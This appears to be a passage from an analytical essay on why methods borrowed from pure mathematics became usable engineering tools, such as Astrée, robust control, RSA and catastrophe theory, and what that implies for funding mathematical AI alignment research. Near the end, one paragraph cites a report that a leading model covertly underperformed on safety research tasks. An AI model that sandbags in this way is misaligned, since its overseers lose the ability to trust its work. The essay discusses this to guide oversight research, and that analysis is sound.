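Robust control is the only usable tool that clearly followed an engineering failure, in which a simulated submarine surfaced by accident. Astrée's developers began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, and Airbus mainly wanted to reduce the cost of checking such programs. If we relaxed the condition to include any problem that engineers were already working on, all three usable tools would qualify, but so would motion planning for robots made of moving units, which is still at level 1.

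Whether engineers can enforce a method's assumptions explains more of the difference. Airbus can forbid its programmers to allocate memory during a flight, and CompCert's users can run Astrée to show that their source code has no run-time errors. But nobody can enforce the assumption that a radio signal travels equally far in every direction. Robust control is an exception. It is usable even though engineers can't dictate the size of the error in their model and can only estimate it and design for a larger one. The robot arm is a partial exception for the opposite reason. Its builder could fix its base to a grid and restrict its moves, as the theorem requires, but no one is known to have built such an arm and used the planner on it.

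All three usable tools came as software that engineers could run without understanding the proofs. This is partly true by definition, since level 4 requires users who did not invent the method. Software alone is not enough. The planner for the robot arm is easy to run but still at level 1, and MATLAB users had a robust control toolbox 27 years before Airbus routinely used H∞ methods.

Early comparison with existing methods was less common among the usable tools. Researchers compared sheaves with a Kalman filter after four years and singular learning theory with ordinary curvature after three, while none of the usable tools had a comparable test in its first decade. This doesn't mean that comparisons do harm. Machine-learning researchers share data sets, which makes comparisons easy, and a fair test can reveal early that a method adds little. The result also depends on when we start counting.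 Leroy compared CompCert's code with GCC's in his 2009 paper, which is early for CompCert but late for machine-checked compilers.

The factor that best fits the difference is whether a tool had a patient user. Airbus worked with Astrée's developers from the early 2000s, and it used H∞ methods on spacecraft for 17 years before they became routine. It had adopted CompCert by 2018, though how long it had been involved is less clear. DARPA and the Air Force were also patient, but they funded research on homology without supplying a sensor network that needed checking.

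Airbus was the user in all three cases. It builds aircraft in which one error can kill hundreds of people, and it can afford specialists. We cannot tell from three cases at one company whether patience mattered more than the high stakes or the money for specialists.

### What an observer could have seen in advance

Someone judging abstract interpretation in 1977 could have seen that the method was sound, but not that an aircraft maker would adopt it. By 2001, when work on Astrée began, the prospects were much clearer, because the researchers already knew Airbus and the restricted kind of program it wanted to check. Similarly, by 2006 Airbus had flown H∞ controllers on several spacecraft, and engineers knew the controllers were too large.

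The useful signs therefore appeared when somebody started building a particular tool, which could be decades after the first engineering paper. Adoption was fairly quick after that, taking about three years for Astrée, nine for fixed-structure control, and at most nine for CompCert, from Leroy's paper to its use at Airbus.

An observer at the start of a project can find out whether engineers already have the problem, who controls the theorem's assumptions, how well the existing method works, and whether a user is offering real data. The observer learns only later whether the software is easy enough to use and whether the user stays. Staying may also be a result of success rather than a cause. Airbus, for example, would probably have lost interest in Astrée if the 1,200 false alarms had remained. The explanation that fits the record best is therefore less useful for prediction than it looks.

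### Catastrophe theory

Two imports outside the eight cases provide a check on these explanations. It is a weak check, because their outcomes were already well known.

The mathematician René Thom developed catastrophe theory from topology to explain how smooth changes can cause sudden jumps. He showed that, under certain conditions, systems with at most four controlling factors have only seven basic kinds of jump. The most widely used is the *cusp*, which has two factors.

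A springy beam squeezed from both ends is a good example. Let *x* be the height of its middle, *a* the compression beyond the point where it buckles, and *b* an upward push. In suitable units, its energy near that point is roughly:

energy = *x*⁴/4 − *ax*²/2 − *bx*

The beam rests where the energy is lowest nearby, which requires *x*³ − *ax* − *b* = 0. Suppose *a* = 3 and the beam bulges downwards. As the push *b* grows from 0 to 2, the middle rises slowly from *x* = −1.73 to −1. The lower resting position then disappears, and the beam snaps up to *x* = 2. If we remove the push, the beam stays up until we push down with a force of 2. If *a* is zero or negative, the beam moves without snapping.

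In *Catastrophe Theory*, the British mathematician Zeeman (1976) applied the cusp to beams, but also to dogs, arguments, wars and stock-market crashes. In his model, a dog's behaviour depends on its rage, which he proposed to measure by how far its mouth is open, and its fear, measured by how far its ears are flattened. An angry dog that becomes steadily more frightened keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly flees. Zeeman thought the most important applications might be in biology and the social sciences, where other mathematics had achieved little.

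Mechanics supplies the energy formula for the beam. Zeeman had no such formula for the dog and suggested that brain states might play the same role. His model of disturbances at Gartree Prison in 1972 had a similar weakness, because it measured "tension" by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) generally defends the theory but accepts most of the criticism that this model's variables were arbitrary and its statistics poor.

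The best-known critics were Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*. They argued that many of the social models merely restated that sudden changes happen, used no deep mathematics, and did worse than simpler tools. Poston (1978), defending the theory in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, pointed to published letters that accused the same critics of errors and misquotations in an earlier article. According to Rosser, even Sussmann and Zahler accepted that the theory could work in physics and engineering, where models follow from known laws.

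Johnson and Lacher's *Catastrophe Theory* (1983), a review for the US Navy, reached a similar conclusion. In it, the mathematician Ian Stewart called the physical applications sound and most of the social ones speculative. He explained that physicists can find Ohm's law by using a uniform wire of pure copper at a steady temperature, but researchers cannot yet purify a dog in the same way.

This split is a better test than comparing different branches of mathematics, because the theory and its age were the same on both sides. The two sides differed in whether anyone could establish the theory's assumptions. The case counts against the idea that an existing failure to prevent is enough to make a theory usable, since prison riots and market crashes were real problems long before Thom. Difficulty of use was not the main obstacle either, because Zeeman told readers they could apply the theory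 without following its proof.

Some of catastrophe theory survived. Rosser cites a 1986 model of trout in the Great Lakes, used to study how to maximise catches without collapsing the population, and notes that other researchers use similar models without mentioning the theory. *Elementary catastrophes underlying bifurcations of vector fields and PDEs* (2023) lists recent uses in problems about crowd density and liquid crystals.

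A related idea is that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a sudden change. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) describes such warning signs as widely used, but they belong to bifurcation theory, which Henri Poincaré began in the 1880s. *Catastrophe theory and its critics* tries to rehabilitate Thom's theory on philosophical grounds, but grants that the theory's practical results were limited. The behavioural uses that researchers tested against data reached adoption level 2, and none is known to have gone further in about fifty years.

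### Number theory in cryptography

Number theory was much more successful. People who wanted to exchange secret messages used to have to share a key first, perhaps by courier. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed *public-key cryptography*, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the recipient can decrypt it. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical system, RSA, based on eighteenth-century number theory.

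Suppose the recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The exponent 7 works because 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the secret exponent, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

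The theorem guarantees that the recipient gets the right message, but keeping the message secret from an eavesdropper depends on the unproved assumption that factoring large numbers is hard.

Public-key cryptography was in web browsers by the mid-1990s, a lag of under 20 years, and official standards accept it, which puts it at level 5. The need came first, since an online shopper can't exchange keys in person with every shop. Users needed no mathematics because the browser did the calculations. No single patient user stands out, so a patient user can't explain this success, though a very large market may have served the same purpose. An early comparison with the existing method also mattered little, because couriers could not have carried keys between every shopper and every shop.

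Designers can choose long keys, but they can't make factoring hard. They have to assume it is, and attackers have tested that assumption for decades. As Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December, cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

AI has made those attempts much stronger. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model helped weaken HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and improve attacks on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither result affected a system in use.

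The December findings do concern cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that help secure the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the newer post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected.

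*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", although the National Security Agency urged a faster switch to the newer standards on the most sensitive networks. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. His advice was for planning and is not evidence that anyone has broken RSA.

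Number theory is still a clear success, but the episode shows that an import can lose level 5. Certifiers had accepted a mathematical assumption that nobody had proved. Astrée's soundness theorem is safer in this respect, because new mathematics cannot overturn a correct proof. The theorem's assumptions may still be false on a particular aircraft, however. Attacks can also increase trust. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), hopes that AI will leave people with real confidence in the problems that survive.

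The ten cases suggest that a method became a usable tool when two conditions held. People already needed a job done that the existing method did badly, and somebody could enforce, measure or attack the new method's assumptions. The coverage test, sheaves and cube complexes don't meet the first condition, since existing methods work well enough for most users. The social uses of catastrophe theory don't meet the second. Neither, for now, does singular learning theory, because engineers can't yet check how closely real training follows its idealised version. The two conditions together fit the cases better than any of the five explanations alone, but they came from these cases, so only new ones can test them.

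### Is it only a matter of time?

Age separates the usable tools from the rest of the original eight cases. The three usable tools all date from 1981 or earlier, and the other five cases from 2002 or later. However, the selection method left out failed imports from the 1970s, such as catastrophe theory, which is older than abstract interpretation and whose social applications never became usable tools. Number theory took less time to become usable than any of the three.

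Time probably helps mathematics become a usable tool. Astrée's analyses would have been infeasible on the computers of 1977. Engineers also need years to learn unfamiliar methods, and some of the newer methods borrowed from mathematics may not have been around long enough.

If time were all that mattered, the newer imports would take as long as the older ones, 27 to 46 years. Robot planning with cube complexes would come into routine use between 2029 and 2048, and the homology test between 2032 and 2051. If need and checkable assumptions matter more, both will probably stay out of routine use unless someone finds a user whose problem existing methods can't solve, such as an army whose sensors can't get a satellite signal.

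## What the record implies for dividing research effort

Sceptics can turn the record of imports into an argument about alignment:

1. Structures borrowed from pure mathematics rarely became usable engineering tools, and those that did took decades.
2. Alignment agendas that start from abstract mathematics resemble those imports.
3. Such agendas will therefore rarely produce usable tools, and any tools will take decades.

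If this is right, funders may want to give these agendas only a small share of the available money and researchers.

### How well the comparison fits

Three of the six engineering cases became usable tools, but the cases were hand-picked and the true rate could be 2% or 50%, so the evidence doesn't show that abstract mathematics rarely becomes usable. The claim that it takes decades has more support, although most of the 27 to 46 years passed before anyone started building a particular tool. An alignment agenda that already has a user is closer to Astrée in 2001, which Airbus was using within about three years, than to the Cousots' theory in 1977.

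Neural networks are also much easier to study than most of the systems in the engineering cases. To test the coverage theorem properly, somebody has to scatter sensors over a real field. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure*, an essay on mathematics in machine learning, points out that researchers can read all of a model's parameters and every calculation it performs. They can also copy a model, change it and retrain it, which let Wang and Murfet train 100 networks to test one set of bracket strings. This applies only to models whose parameters are available to researchers, but there are many of those.

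Alignment lacks two things that helped Airbus. The C standard defined a run-time error, and aviation regulators had a procedure for accepting mathematical evidence. Nobody has a comparable definition of an AI system that does what its users intend, and no certifier is known to accept a theorem as evidence that a system does this. AI developers also release new leading models within months, so a method that is slow to develop may be ready only after the models it was designed for have been replaced.

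Easy experiments should help alignment agendas reach levels 2 and 3 sooner than the older imports did. Singular learning theory, for example, reached level 2 within three years. Levels 4 and 5 are harder because the definition and the certifier are missing. The comparison with older imports is therefore a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but a funder should adjust it for each agenda. Even an accurate forecast of slow, rare success wouldn't determine how much to spend, because one success might make up for many failures.

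### The case for more mathematics and the case for less

Theorists who study the foundations of agency tend to favour a large mathematical share. They argue that work on today's models already attracts many researchers, so one more theorist adds more than one more experimenter. They also expect a higher payoff, because a theorem could cover situations that no experiment can safely reach. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for dangerous AI for much the same reason. The Alignment Project's *Learning Theory*, a British fund's list of open questions, warns that without a theory of training, developers are "building AGI through trial-and-error". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work.)

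The shortage of theorists is a weaker reason to put more effort into theory than it sounds. An area can be short of people because everyone has overlooked it or because those who tried it made no progress.

Researchers who prefer experiments on existing models tend to favour giving theory a small share of the effort. They point to the long lags between theory and practical use, and to the weak feedback theorists get when they study systems nobody has built. The record of machine learning gives them some support. According to The Gradient, carefully designed, mathematically principled networks have brought only marginal improvements in the past decade, while larger models and data sets brought abilities that no theory had predicted.

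The essay argues that mathematics is as relevant as ever, but predicts that it will be used more to explain results afterwards and less to guarantee them in advance. That would be good for science but disappointing for safety, since an explanation comes too late if the failure was irreversible. Some supporters of theory concede that their work may not be ready in time, and that they should demonstrate its value on real models.

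### What funders pay for now

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. New partners later raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams applied, 101 reached the shortlist and 60 won grants. The £27 million averages about £450,000 per grant, and the maximum grant is £1 million, according to The Alignment Project.

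The winners work in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but UK AISI doesn't publish a split between theory and experiment. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead a project that applies the mathematics of incentives and information to controlling AI. Another project, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, will test a training method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution.

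The Stanford project changes the system to suit the mathematics. Singular learning theory assumes an idealised kind of training that developers don't use. If a training method with a known distribution worked at scale, theorists could ask developers to use it, much as Airbus can forbid its programmers to write code that allocates memory during a flight.

Money also comes from sources other than the Alignment Project. ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, and Resolution, which Timaeus's leaders helped to found, has a $160 million grant. Both budgets also pay for work that is not abstract mathematics, so we can't infer the mathematical share of alignment funding from them either. But they suggest that agendas with roots in abstract mathematics can attract large sums.

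### A model with invented numbers

A simple model can show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a research project succeeds with some probability, and its result loses a fixed fraction of its relevance every year before it is ready:

value = probability × payoff × (1 − yearly loss)^years

In an example with invented numbers, a long-term mathematics project has a 5% chance of producing a result with a value of 100 after 20 years, and a short-term experimental project has a 40% chance of producing one with a value of 5 after two years. Results lose 10% of their relevance each year.

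- Long bet: 0.05 × 100 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.6
- Short bet: 0.40 × 5 × 0.9² = 1.6
- Long bet if AI cuts the wait to four years: 0.05 × 100 × 0.9⁴ = 3.3

The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, before the long bet overtook the short one.

| Input | Value in the example | Long bet wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long bet succeeds | 5% | above about 13% |
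| Payoff of the long bet | 100 | above about 270 |
| Wait for the long bet | 20 years | below about 11 years |
| Relevance lost per year, for both bets | 10% | below about 5% |

Which bet is better in this example depends on the delay. If results kept all their relevance despite the delay, the long bet would be worth 5 and the short bet 2. Someone who expects today's kind of AI to be obsolete soon will therefore prefer the short bet, even if she agrees with the theorists about the chance of success and the payoff.

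Faster AI progress could help the long bet, but it could also make results obsolete sooner. With a wait of four years, the long bet is again the worse choice if both bets lose more than about 37% of their relevance a year.

The payoff is the easiest input to inflate. A theorist who claims that success would be worth 1,000 wins the comparison even with a wait of 20 years. Funders should ask what the proposed guarantee would cover before accepting that figure, since a proof about a power grid prevents fewer disasters than a proof about AI in general. Funders also can't use the model to divide a whole budget, because the tenth team on an agenda usually adds less than the first. A mixture can therefore be best even when one bet looks better than the other.

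### Does AI shorten the wait?

AI has made one part of the work much faster: writing proofs that a computer can check. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected to need years to write a version that a computer could check. In 2026, dozens of AI agents did it in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and that people gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to prioritize.

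By comparison, the seL4 team needed 20 person-years to write 200,000 lines of proof. Proof length is a rough measure of difficulty, especially across different proof assistants, but writing proofs clearly takes far less work than it did.

The Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof assistant Lean had an exact statement to prove and a published proof to follow. A program confirmed that their statement matched the one in Lean's main library. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task, called the result extraordinary, but he says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Nobody has yet written down the statement that agents should prove for alignment.

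AI can also do alignment experiments once someone has decided what to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them and comparing scores on several benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

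Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a developer could afford many more attempts by agents.

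People supplied the benchmarks, which had to be good. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also left out problems where success is hard to measure, such as supervising an AI whose work people can't judge. The mathematical agendas are meant to solve those problems.

### Choosing what to work on

AI is not as good at choosing research directions, a skill often called *research taste*. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this skill by showing AI models 92 pairs of proposed safety experiments and asking which was better in each pair. Experienced researchers had already rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the revised ratings 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

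With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The *TASTE* test may not have given the people or the models enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and it contains no proposals for pure theory.

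*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the research published up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with papers from 2026. The models found the right general directions but rarely the concrete approaches that people went on to use. Expert reviewers thought the AI proposals were least likely to succeed when no human paper shared their ideas. Reviewers can undervalue unusual ideas, but this result gives funders little reason to expect AI to choose speculative research for them.

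### Was proof the bottleneck?

How much AI shortens the wait for a usable tool depends on which work took the time. In seL4, most of the time went into the proof, which took about 33 times as much work as the abstract specification. AI could now save most of that time.

None of the other engineering cases fits that pattern so clearly. Astrée's developers started with a sound method and spent their time reducing false alarms. Control theorists had solved the H∞ problem by 1989, but not yet for the kind of controllers engineers wanted. The main theorems behind the coverage test date from 2006, but nobody has tried the test in the field or adopted it. Faster proofs would have changed little in any of these cases.

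Logical induction's main theorem was also proved in 2016. Singular learning theory is a mixed case. A proof linking Bayesian learning to ordinary training would help it a great deal, but someone would first have to specify which networks and training methods the proof should cover.

AI that writes code and runs experiments could still speed up the building stage, which took about three to nine years for the older imports. The long wait before that stage is harder to shorten. In the invented example, if building takes four of the 20 years and AI removes all four, the long bet's value rises from 0.6 to 0.9, still below 1.6. If AI removes half of the 20 years, the value rises to 1.7 and the long bet barely wins. Cutting the wait to four years would require AI to help find definitions and users as well.

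There is also a security reason to treat proofs and specifications differently. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that a leading model quietly did worse work on safety research. A proof checker would reject an invalid proof from such a model, but it would accept a correct proof of a badly chosen statement. People therefore need to use the time they save on proofs to check the statements being proved.

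### Questions for a proposal

UK AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. The cases suggest more specific questions, which the table applies to singular learning theory.

| Question for the applicants | Answer for singular learning theory |
|---|---|
| Who already has this problem, and what do they use now? | AI developers, who use benchmarks, influence functions and trial and error |
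| Which assumption is most likely to be false, and who can check or enforce it? | That ordinary training resembles Bayesian learning. Nobody can check this for a large model yet |
| Does the method beat the simplest serious alternative? | It beat reweighting by length. No direct test against influence functions is known |
| Is the missing piece a proof, a definition or a user? | All three, but mainly a definition of the internal structure that signals future misbehaviour |
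| Has anyone outside the team tested it? | Yes, a group at UCLA, with mixed results |
| What result would make the team stop? | No agreed answer is known |

The answers are better than they would have been for the coverage test at the same age, mainly because outsiders have already tested the theory on real models. But the answers don't yet justify paying for a finished safety tool.

A funder can deal with this by releasing money in stages. Small grants for theory need no product at the end, and a negative result can be enough to justify one. Doyle's counterexample cost very little and changed how engineers treated optimal controllers. Large grants for building tools should depend on results that an outsider can observe. For singular learning theory, four such gates would be:

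1. **Assumptions.** The team trains many small language models in the ordinary way and predicts beforehand which of two solutions will be more common. The bracket experiment was a start, but one of its two sets of strings changed λ in an unintended way. If the predictions fail, the funder pays only for work on the theory of ordinary training.
2. **Comparison.** Patterning beats influence functions on the equal terms that level 3 would require, with a third party choosing the benchmark afterwards. If it doesn't, developers have no reason to switch.
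3. **Prediction.** Another team prepares 20 language models with equal test scores, ten of which misbehave in a setting that it keeps secret. The applicants have to pick out the ten from internal structure alone. Guessing would get eight or more right only about 1% of the time. Ordinary curvature and sparse autoencoders should take the same test, since they may do just as well. The Alignment Project has a related question on its list, whether learning coefficients can predict changes in a model's honesty.
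4. **Outside use.** A developer applies the method to two successive models without help from its inventors, and pays for the computing itself.

The third gate matters most for safety, and it is also the easiest to make too lenient. A model that another team deliberately trained to misbehave may have a more obvious internal structure than one that went wrong by accident. The funder should therefore include some models whose misbehaviour nobody intended, even if they take longer to collect.
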